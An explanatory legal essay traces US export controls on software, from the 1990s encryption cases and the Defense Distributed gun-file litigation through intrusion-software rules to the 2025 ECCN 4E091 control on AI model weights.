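Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under ECCN 5D002, the entry for encryption software. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a license to export an electronic copy if it included 5D002 software. The district court ruled against him in 1998, finding encryption software "especially functional rather than expressive" (quoted in the case digest Internet Library).

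In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a three-judge Sixth Circuit panel reversed that decision. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting the code. The government must then show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would materially reduce them. Richey had refused to make that inquiry in *Karn*.

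Martin did not decide whether the export rules passed this test. Commerce had changed them after the judges heard argument, so he sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that everything is an expressive means of communicating ideas about itself. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) endorses this criticism. The criticism is stronger against Martin's short reasoning than against Fletcher's, because Fletcher had evidence that cryptographers write source code for each other to read, whereas nobody makes padlocks to communicate ideas.

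In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment applied to the source code of a program that decoded the copy protection on DVDs, but it upheld an injunction against distributing the code. The court, as quoted by Rozenshtein, called this a "content-neutral regulation with an incidental effect on a speech component", because the injunction was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it. *Corley* therefore supports restrictions on functional code. But because a judge had issued the injunction, the court did not need to consider whether licensing officials had too much discretion or too much time, which was the objection that decided *Bernstein*.

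### Which rulings are binding

A federal appeals court's published decision binds the district courts in its circuit and later panels of the same court, but a district court's decision does not bind other judges.

| Decision | What the court held | Binding today? |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, district court, 1996 | The government could control the diskette | No |
| *Bernstein*, district court, 1996 and 1997 | Both sets of encryption rules were unlawful prior restraints | No |
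| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit panel, 1999 | The Commerce rules were an unlawful prior restraint | No, because the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | Yes, in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | The First Amendment covers code, but a court may restrict it for what it does | Yes, in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |

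*Freedman* binds every U.S. court, but no surviving decision from these cases applies it to export licenses for code. A developer in California who relied on *Bernstein* would be citing an opinion with no legal force, though a judge might still find its reasoning persuasive.

People often overstate what the cases established. In June 2000 Karn wrote on his website that two appeals courts had held that the First Amendment protects source code, although the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion nearly nine months earlier. In 2026 the digital rights group EFF, which had represented Bernstein, criticized the export order against Anthropic and said the 1990s litigation had helped establish that "code is speech." That claim is fair but incomplete. The only binding appellate decision from the three export cases is *Junger*, and the judges in that case left open whether national security could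 justify the controls.

### The January 2000 rule

The White House announced a new encryption policy on September 16, 1999. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration put it into effect on January 14, 2000, with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The rule let people export publicly available source code without any review, under a license exception called TSU (technology and software unrestricted). They had to send the bureau the code's web address or a copy by the time of export, which they could do by email. People who later reused the code did not have to do the same.

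This exception covered code that others could build into commercial products without agreeing to pay a fee or royalty. An ordinary copyright notice did not disqualify the code, so most open-source software could qualify. A different exception allowed export on similar terms if the author charged royalties.

The bureau also stopped requiring people who posted public source code to check where each downloader was. They still could not knowingly send it to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there. The code remained subject to the EAR, because Commerce had permitted its export without restoring the exclusion that applied to other published software.

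For commercial products, the bureau expanded License Exception ENC, the standing permission for encryption items. After one technical review, a company could sell encryption of any strength to foreign businesses and individuals without promising to build in key recovery. It could start selling 30 days after filing a complete review request unless the bureau objected. Foreign governments could buy only "retail" products without a license, meaning widely available products that needed little support from the seller and had encryption that users could not easily change. Companies could also share encryption technology with most of their foreign employees in the United States without a review.

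In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and stopped distinguishing between governments and other customers there.

### Why the government gave way

The lawsuits are one explanation for the new policy. The announcement came four months after the government lost in the Ninth Circuit, and the rule freed the kind of code that all three plaintiffs wanted to publish. It also disrupted their cases. Karn (2000) wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he let his own be dismissed as moot because, for practical purposes, he had "got everything" he wanted. But no court order was forcing Commerce to act. Patel's injunction was still suspended, and the government had won in the district courts in *Karn* and *Junger*. Even a final victory for Bernstein would not obviously have required Commerce to let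 companies sell finished products to foreign banks, a large part of the new policy.

Industry pressure explains that part better. In the text accompanying the January rule, the Bureau of Export Administration promised new opportunities for US companies. It also acknowledged their worry that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members, and said it would make sure US exporters were not disadvantaged if that happened. The October rule followed nine months later. IBM, Microsoft, Sun and Citigroup were among those that commented on the January rule, according to the bureau, although the main decisions had been made by then.

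The availability of foreign encryption products cannot explain the timing on its own, because they were already common in 1996, when the government let officials ignore them. It did make the industry's complaint harder to dismiss, since a control that sends customers to foreign suppliers costs American companies sales and protects few secrets.

Failed enforcement is the weakest explanation for the change in 2000. Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann investigation in January 1996, yet by the end of that year the government had made its rules on posting code online stricter and more explicit. Enforcement mattered more after 2000, when government lawyers ended *Bernstein* by promising not to apply parts of the remaining rules.

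The new policy was probably broad mainly because of commercial competition, while the lawsuits probably did more to secure the exception for public source code. The evidence for the lawsuits' role is circumstantial. The bureau said it made the exception "in part" to take account of open-source development, and it did not mention the lawsuits in that explanation.

### Fewer notices, 2008 to 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) removed the special limits on Americans' technical help to foreigners working on encryption, because the agency's ordinary technology controls already covered such help. The bureau's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) took publicly available mass-market encryption programs in object code out of the EAR, along with some other public object code.

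By 2021, a notice about public source code also had a stronger effect than in 2000. Once the author emailed it, the code was no longer subject to the EAR, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), a rule that took effect on March 29, 2021, ended most of the email notices about public encryption software. Source code that uses standard cryptography now stops being subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as soon as someone makes it public. BIS expected this to eliminate about 80 percent of the notices, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson. The rule also carried out changes agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which participating governments coordinate controls on conventional arms and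 dual-use goods.

Authors must still send a notice for "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished encryption methods, as Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains. The same rule ended the annual report for many mass-market products and let companies classify more of them without asking BIS first. It did not change the classification and reporting duties for other commercial encryption products, according to Venable's *Export Administration Rules Are Revised to Eliminate Reporting Requirements* (2021).

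### How encryption is controlled now

Encryption software is still on the Commerce Control List under ECCN 5D002. Unless an exclusion or exception applies, an exporter needs a license to send it anywhere except Canada. Section 742.15(b) of the EAR sets the conditions under which public source code is exempt from these controls. License Exception ENC covers most commercial encryption software that is not public.

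Suppose a programmer in Oregon writes a messaging program that uses the Advanced Encryption Standard, a published cipher, and posts the source code where anyone may download and share it. The code matches the description in 5D002, but because it is public and uses standard cryptography, it is outside the EAR from the moment she posts it. She does not have to email anyone or check who downloads it, and she can post a compiled version too. If her program relied on a company's secret cipher, she would first have to send the web address to BIS and to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator.

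**A commercial product.** Now suppose a company in Denver sells a backup program with the same cipher to large businesses, and keeps the source code private. The program is also 5D002 software, and the company wants to sell it to a bank in Brazil. License Exception ENC sorts products into three groups, which the law firm Wiley describes in *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*:

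| Paragraph of ENC | Examples | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Ordinary products not listed in the other two | Classify the product itself and, unless it is exempt, report it once a year |
| (b)(2) | Network infrastructure, private source code, quantum cryptography | Ask BIS for a formal classification; in some cases report twice a year or get a license |
| (b)(3) | Many encryption chips and components, non-standard cryptography, digital forensics | Same as (b)(2) |

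The backup program belongs in (b)(1), so the company can classify it, ship it to the bank and include it in its next annual report. If the company also sells a simple home version to the general public, that version can qualify as a mass-market product under a less restrictive entry, 5D992.c, and usually needs no annual report.

The bank might then ask for the source code so its own engineers can inspect it. Private source code falls under (b)(2), so the company would have to file a classification request before sending it. The company would not need to file the request if it published the same code for anyone to download.

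## Gun files, intrusion tools and image-analysis software, 2012 to 2021

While the Commerce Department was loosening its rules on published encryption, the government tried to control other kinds of digital files. In 2013 the State Department treated files for making guns as munitions, and control over them later passed to Commerce. Commerce also proposed controls on hacking tools in 2015, and in 2020 it began controlling a type of AI software that finds objects in satellite images.

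### The letter to Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed, a Texas organization that promotes homemade guns, began posting free gun files online in 2012. Some were for 3D printers, and the best-known was for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the files hundreds of thousands of times. The organization later wanted to post files for computer-controlled mills, which cut parts out of metal.

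On May 8, 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down until it had approval to post them. The department said the files appeared to be technical data about firearms on the Munitions List, and that disclosing such data to a foreign person was an export. Under that reasoning, posting the files where foreigners could download them was also an export and needed permission in advance. A deliberate violation could bring a fine of more than $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The organization complied, but copies continued to circulate on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

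The organization then asked the State Department to rule on whether the files were munitions. The regulations set a target of 45 days for such a ruling, but the department took nearly two years. It kept most of the files under its licensing rules. For the Ghost Gunner, the organization's own milling machine, it restricted only the files the machine uses to make the part of an AR-15 rifle that federal law treats as the firearm, and left exports of the machine and its manual unrestricted.

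State also maintained that a person needed its approval to put technical data into the public domain for the first time. In June 2015 it proposed adding this requirement to the ITAR and defining "export" to include making technical data available on the internet. It had not adopted either change when an appeals court ruled on the gun files in 2016.

### The Fifth Circuit and files that stay online

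Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the approval requirement was a prior restraint on speech. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let it post files while the case went on. Two of the three Fifth Circuit judges refused the injunction in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

Judge Eugene Davis compared the harm from wrongly refusing the injunction with the harm from wrongly granting it. If the court refused it and Defense Distributed later won, the government would have violated Defense Distributed's rights only temporarily. If the court granted it and the government later won, foreign websites would already have copies of everything posted in the meantime. Those copies would stay online "essentially forever", so a temporary order would in effect be permanent. Defense Distributed answered that its old files were already on The Pirate Bay,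 but Davis replied that it also planned to post new ones.

The majority took no position on whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export. But Davis accepted that publishing them only to US citizens would have been legal.

Judge Edith Jones wrote in dissent that in nearly forty years of munitions controls, the State Department had never before tried to enforce them against someone for posting files on the internet. (Prosecutors, not the State Department, had run the investigation of Philip Zimmermann over PGP.) She considered the license requirement a prior restraint based on the content of the files. State could refuse a license whenever it thought this advisable, and no court could review the refusal. The Ninth Circuit panel had found much the same defects in *Bernstein*.

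A court could apply Davis's reasoning to any file that the government calls dangerous and that people can copy, not just to gun files. The publisher could not then publish it until the case ended. Defense Distributed had waited more than three years by the time of the ruling. The reasoning is weaker where the file is already widely available and the publisher has nothing new to add.

### From munition to dual-use item

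In April 2018 the government was still telling the trial court that 3D-printed weapons posed "unique threats to world peace". It settled later that month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v United States Department of State* (2019). State agreed to modify the Munitions List temporarily so Defense Distributed could distribute the files immediately, and to send a letter authorizing their publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to block the settlement, and a federal judge in Seattle struck it down in 2019.

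As part of a more lasting change already under way, State proposed on May 24, 2018 to remove most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms from the Munitions List because, it said, they did not give the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. Commerce proposed the same day to take over control of whatever State removed. The files would move with the guns, as technical data about them.

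The transfer created a problem that the munitions rules did not have, because the EAR's exclusion for published material would have ended control of a gun file as soon as somebody posted it. Commerce at first proposed no change to the exclusion because it thought its existing rules were adequate. Many commenters on the two proposals disagreed, and Commerce added section 734.7(c) to its final rule of January 23, 2020.

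### What section 734.7(c) covers

The paragraph keeps a file subject to the EAR even after someone has posted it online, if the file meets three conditions. It must be software or technology for producing a firearm, frame or receiver controlled under certain entries on the Commerce list. It must be in an electronic format, "such as AMF or G-code" in the words of the 2024 Code of Federal Regulations. (AMF is a 3D printing file format, and G-code is a command language for machine tools.) It must also be "ready for insertion" into a machine that will use it to make a frame, receiver or complete firearm.

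Suppose a hobbyist in Arizona has four items to share: G-code for milling an AR-15 receiver, a design drawing of the same receiver that a user must convert before a machine can read it, G-code for a magazine, and a printed book about the other three. Under the paragraph's wording, only the receiver's G-code remains controlled once it is public. The drawing is not ready for insertion into a machine, a magazine is neither a firearm nor a receiver, and the book is in print rather than posted on the internet.

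Commerce denied that it was deregulating anything. Its final rule required authorization to export the transferred guns to any country, and to release related technology and software to foreign persons in the United States. The Washington State Attorney General's Office said that loopholes would in practice allow unlimited distribution of the files. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown, repeated the states' argument that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files. Both criticisms are partly right. The paragraph stops people from posting a finished file, the simplest way around the control, but it does little about a design that needs one more step on a home computer.

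Even so, the drafting is a useful template. Commerce defined a narrow class of files by what a machine can do with them and withdrew the exclusion for published material for that class alone. It did not have to abolish the exclusion or decide whether gun files in general are speech. It had done something similar for encryption in 1996, but as part of moving a whole field of software from one list to another. An agency that wanted to keep controlling model weights after publication would need a similar paragraph.

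### No review of the transfer

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia challenged both final rules on the day they came out, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the usual statute for suing federal agencies over their regulations. The trial judge thought they would probably win, because Commerce had given no warning of section 734.7(c) and so nobody had been able to comment on it. The judge said the change had come "out of left field" and blocked State from giving up control of the gun files.

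In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a panel reversed that order by two votes to one, without deciding whether the agencies had acted properly. It held that courts could not review either rule:

- **State's rule.** The states argued that the bar on reviewing "the designation" of defense articles, which Karn had run into, protects only decisions to add an item. Judge Ryan Nelson answered that the Arms Export Control Act gives the President power to "designate" items and never separately grants a power to remove them. If designating did not include removing, decades of removals would have been unlawful.
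- **Commerce's rule.** The Export Control Reform Act exempts everything Commerce does under it from the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions. The APA is also what normally waives the federal government's immunity from such suits, so the states had no other basis for suing.

Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had required advance notice to its committees only for removals. He thought this showed that Congress regarded adding and removing as different powers and had shielded only additions from court review.

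The Ninth Circuit's decision took effect on May 26, 2021, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) told applicants to seek licenses for the files from Commerce from that date. The ruling applies equally to people who want stricter controls and people who want looser ones. A company that thinks Commerce has listed its software for bad reasons, or without notice, cannot challenge the listing under the APA. It can still argue that the control violates the Constitution, because the states' case did not involve that question.

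### Are gun files speech?

The export litigation never answered this question, but a case about state law has come closer. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute files that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient was outside the state or had a manufacturer's license. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law.

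On February 12, 2026, a three-judge Third Circuit panel ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not "purely functional code" that has no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys, if anything.

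Krause rejected the comparison between code and a musical score that the Sixth Circuit had made in *Junger*. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She thought code was more like navigational charts, which courts have treated as technical tools rather than speech even though they contain plenty of information.

The plaintiffs lost because their complaint listed file types without explaining what each file did, which ones a printer could use, or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add these details, and they declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the Liberator files are speech. It acknowledged that design and manufacturing files may not fit the distinction between source code and object code that earlier courts had relied on. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech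 Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided that judges find the code expressive enough.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and it conflicts with *Junger*. Under *Junger*, a programmer in Ohio who publishes source code can make the government justify a restriction simply because source code is a means of exchanging ideas. A programmer in Pennsylvania must first show that people use the particular code that way, and a bare claim that "code is speech" would not be enough. The evidence that Bernstein gathered from cryptographers in the 1990s would probably meet the Third Circuit's test.

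The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in an order dated April 10 (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26, a step that requires only one justice's interest (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026).

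Defense Distributed resumed publishing its files in 2020. Its website screens visitors and blocks people outside the United States, as well as New Jersey residents without a federal firearms license. The controls have changed how the original publisher distributes the files, but they cannot remove the copies already on other sites.

### Intrusion software

Gun files are easy to recognize, but hacking tools are harder to define because people who defend computers use many of the same techniques as people who attack them.

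In December 2013, after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". They defined this as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or changes the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a traveler with an infected laptop would then have been an exporter.

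The control on technology caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it is real by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The exploit can easily meet the definition of intrusion software, and an explanation of how to build it can then count as technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015, BIS proposed US rules that would have required a license to export to every destination except Canada. It also planned a policy of presumptive denial for tools that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

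Suppose a researcher in Texas found a serious flaw in a German company's software. Under the proposal, she might have needed a license to send the company a working exploit, or to discuss it with an Indian colleague in the same office. She could have avoided the license by publishing everything, but that would have told attackers about the flaw before the company could fix it. The proposal put the heaviest burden on private disclosure, which security researchers generally regard as the responsible course.

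Many security companies and researchers objected. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and in 2016 the United States went back to its Wassenaar partners to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also replaced the control on tools for "operation" of intrusion software with a narrower one on tools for its "command and control".

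BIS issued its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the controlled tools to most destinations without a license. ACE is not available for embargoed countries such as Iran, and is restricted for government customers in a longer list of countries, including China and Russia. Exporters also cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

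The first version relied almost entirely on what the software does, and because an exploit works the same way whoever runs it, the rule also restricted defenders. The later version still starts from the software's function, but its controls also depend on who will receive the tool and why. An AI model that can find and exploit flaws presents the same difficulty, which arose again in June 2026 when concern about cyber capabilities led to the order against Anthropic's models.

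### The 0D521 entry for satellite imagery

On January 6, 2020, BIS used its 0Y521 holding series to control a kind of AI software. The new entry, ECCN 0D521, covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network to analyze geospatial imagery and point clouds automatically. A convolutional network is a type of AI model suited to images, and a point cloud is a set of measured points that together describe a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

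1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples.
2. Adjust the positive examples so that they match in scale, color and rotation.
3. Train the network on the examples to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

An exporter needed a license to send such software anywhere except Canada. BIS put the control into effect on the day it published the rule and took comments afterward. It could move this fast because it was acting alone, whereas the intrusion software rule had to follow a text that dozens of governments had negotiated.

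The description was so specific that it caused much less alarm than the 2015 proposal had. It did not cover a program that lacked a graphical interface or skipped the rotation step, or a general-purpose toolkit for training neural networks. A developer could therefore escape the control by leaving out one feature. The control also did not apply to software that someone had published without restriction, because BIS did not add a paragraph like 734.7(c).

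The entry controlled a program for training and using a neural network but did not mention the weights that training produced. Someone who exported only the weights would have had a good argument that the entry did not cover them, even though they contained most of what the network had learned.

BIS renewed the entry for a second year in January 2021. Items in the 0Y521 series are reclassified as EAR99 after a year unless BIS renews the listing or gives them a permanent entry. BIS can ordinarily renew a listing only twice, and only if the United States has proposed the same control to its international partners. The series therefore lets the government act before other countries agree, but it is poorly suited to long-term control of software that foreign companies can also write.

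## The classification written for model weights, 2024 to 2026

Commerce's 2020 entry for satellite-image software covered the program that trained a neural network but not the weights. In January 2025 the department wrote an entry for weights alone, ECCN 4E091, which required a license to send the weights of the largest closed models to any country. The entry stayed on the Commerce Control List for 22 months, but Commerce never enforced it.

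### The NTIA report and the ENFORCE Act

The government first studied models whose weights anyone can download. President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to do so in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy, carried out the study and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on July 30, 2024.

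NTIA advised against restricting the open models then available. It considered the risk they added beyond that of closed models and other existing technology, and did not find enough evidence to justify controls. But it wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to restrict future models if the risks grew.

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act. It would have amended ECRA to give Commerce express authority over exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and over Americans who help foreigners develop them. Its supporters thought existing law made it hard to control open models in particular. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3, but it did not become law.

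Commerce went ahead under its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. It mostly covered exports of advanced chips. ECRA let BIS put the rule into effect without taking comments first, but BIS invited them afterward and gave companies until May 15 to comply.

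### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry covered "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations.'" "Parameters" meant any values that a model learns in training. "Operations" meant all calculations in training, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of data), but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

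BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their architectures, and a competitor can work out much of the supporting code, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who only uses it through a chatbot. Once a thief copies the weights, the government has little hope of stopping further copies.

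The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored the weights of models below it around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models. Its experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make activities that threaten national security much easier.

A technical note explained how to count the operations used in training. In a simple network with N parameters, processing one item of data takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working back through the network to correct the weights takes another 4N. Training on D items therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, the items are tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in its training text.

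| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, if the weights were unpublished |

The smaller model falls 4 percent short of the threshold, although its developer trained it on twice as much text as the larger one. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would have put it over. Developers therefore had to keep counting training compute after the main training run, since later fine-tuning could make uncontrolled weights subject to control.

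### Who could receive the weights

An exporter needed a license to send controlled weights to any destination, or to transfer them within a foreign country. BIS eased the requirement for companies based in the United States or in 18 places where it saw a low risk of diversion: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in Europe, and Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand elsewhere. The list left out some friendly countries, including Israel, Poland, Switzerland and India.

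Companies based in listed countries could receive weights under a new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). Eligibility depended on where the company and its ultimate parent were headquartered and where the weights would be stored.

| Recipient | Treatment of the export |
|---|---|
| German company, storing the weights in Germany | License Exception AIA, if the facility met the security conditions |
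| German company, storing the weights in Brazil | The same |
| Brazilian company, storing the weights in Brazil | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| German subsidiary of a Brazilian company | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| Any company, storing the weights in China | License required, with a presumption of denial |

A presumption of denial means that BIS expects to refuse an application unless the applicant gives it a good reason to approve it. The rule's introduction is inconsistent about when this applied. One passage applies the presumption to every application for weights, while another sets a presumption of approval for the listed destinations. The National Law Review described the policy in the second way, which fits the regulation better because it applies the presumption of denial only to companies headquartered outside the listed destinations.

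The Bureau of Industry and Security's license requirement for weights did not cover deemed exports in which a company based in the United States or a listed country let its own permanent regular employees see the weights. An AI developer in San Francisco could therefore give a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff access to them without a license under this requirement.

### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

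License Exception AIA depended on how well the recipient protected the weights. The data center had to meet the government's requirements for highly sensitive cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The data center also needed windowless server rooms and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

The recipient had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. It also had to determine the data rate each connection to the weights needed and cap the connection at that rate. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the recipient had to restrict it to a narrow interface, such as one for asking the model questions.

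This last condition would have covered nearly any ordinary connection. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Moving that much in six months requires about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home broadband.

The recipient also had to screen everyone with access, run a program to detect insider threats, and bar from unescorted access anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo. These requirements were demanding for a commercial data center, and BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet them.

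BIS used an export classification to impose safety obligations, and it could do so only because the exception was voluntary. Under the rule, a company that kept its weights in the United States did not have to meet these conditions, even if its security was poor.

### Foreign models and cloud customers

Some foreign developers would also have needed licenses. A new foreign direct product rule applied to weights trained abroad on servers containing certain advanced chips that were themselves subject to the EAR. If a French company had used such chips in Lyon to train a closed model above the threshold, the weights would have been subject to US export law, even if no American had worked on them and they had never been in the United States. The company could have used License Exception AIA to store them in its own data center in Brazil, but would have needed a US license to sell them to a Brazilian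 firm. Fine-tuning the model afterward on other chips would not have removed the weights from US jurisdiction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also worried about the reverse situation, in which a foreign company trains its model inside the United States. For example, the Texas subsidiary of a Singaporean company could rent a cluster of chips from an American cloud provider. Neither training the model nor handing the weights over to the subsidiary is an ordinary export, but the subsidiary could then send the file to Singapore in an afternoon.

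BIS responded with a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must look into. If the customer or its ultimate parent was based outside the listed countries, the cloud provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding and abetting a violation. Singapore was not on the list, so the provider in Texas would have had to ask.

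### Access without the weights

The rule put no new restriction on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. BIS wanted to control the location of the weights and large chip clusters while letting people around the world use the models. A Brazilian bank that could not get the weights could still use the same model for customer service through the API.

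BIS's conditions for trusted foreign data centers allowed them to run models for customers and provide API access. BIS said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

There is a good case for that choice, because a developer can cut off an API customer, watch for misuse and keep its safeguards in place, but can do none of this once the customer has the weights. The weakness of the choice is that a customer can still learn a good deal from a model's answers and use them to train another model.

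### Why open-weight models were left out

A note to 4E091 excluded any parameters that met the EAR's definition of "published". BIS gave three policy reasons:

- No open-weight model was known to have reached 10²⁶ operations.
- The best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.
- "For now", the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks.

Small research groups, for example, used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies used them to build many of the leading translation applications. BIS cited the NTIA report and repeated its promise to keep watching the risks.

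The Bureau of Industry and Security also had less choice than these reasons imply. Section 734.7, cited at the start of the note, already kept published weights outside the EAR. To control them, the bureau would have needed another exception like the ones for encryption and gun files, and it would have faced constitutional objections. Its guidelines for data centers stated that nothing in them prevented the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

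Oddly, the exclusion restricted private transfers more than public release, as the encryption rules also did. A developer needed a license to send controlled weights privately to one university in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused it. The same developer could post the weights publicly without a license, making them available to everyone, including the Chinese military. BIS was relying on companies to keep their best models closed for commercial reasons.

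#### Closed models weaker than open ones

BIS said it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", because a better model was already free to download. The note meant to implement this policy used a different test, based on training operations. The threshold was the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. An exporter could rely on official guidance about the threshold or ask BIS to classify the model.

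The two tests give different results when the best open model was trained efficiently. Suppose that model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by methods its developer has published, and a less efficient company spends 1.2 × 10²⁶ on a closed model that scores worse. The closed model needs no license under the policy BIS announced, but it needs one under the note because its developer used far more operations than the open model required. The note's exemption could not have helped anyone until matching the best open model took more than 10²⁶ operations.

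#### Fine-tuned versions of open models

People who download an open model often train it further and keep the result private. The Bureau of Industry and Security let them add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of the number in the previous test if that was higher, before the new version lost the benefit of its parent's publication. (The rule's introduction gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself had 2.5.)

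For example, suppose a company started with an open model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Adding 2 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the private version would stay exempt. Adding 3 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the company would need a license to export the result. The allowance made no difference for smaller models, because the total would not reach 10²⁶.

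### Compute as a measure of danger

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It is also a practical measure, because developers set a compute budget before training and so know early whether the rule will apply. Capability tests can be run only once the model exists, and people dispute the results. BIS acknowledged that better measures might be developed.

The 40-bit limit on encryption was a similar threshold, but key length measured how much work it would take to break a message, which was what the government cared about. Training compute is at least two steps removed from danger, because it predicts general ability, which only partly predicts whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

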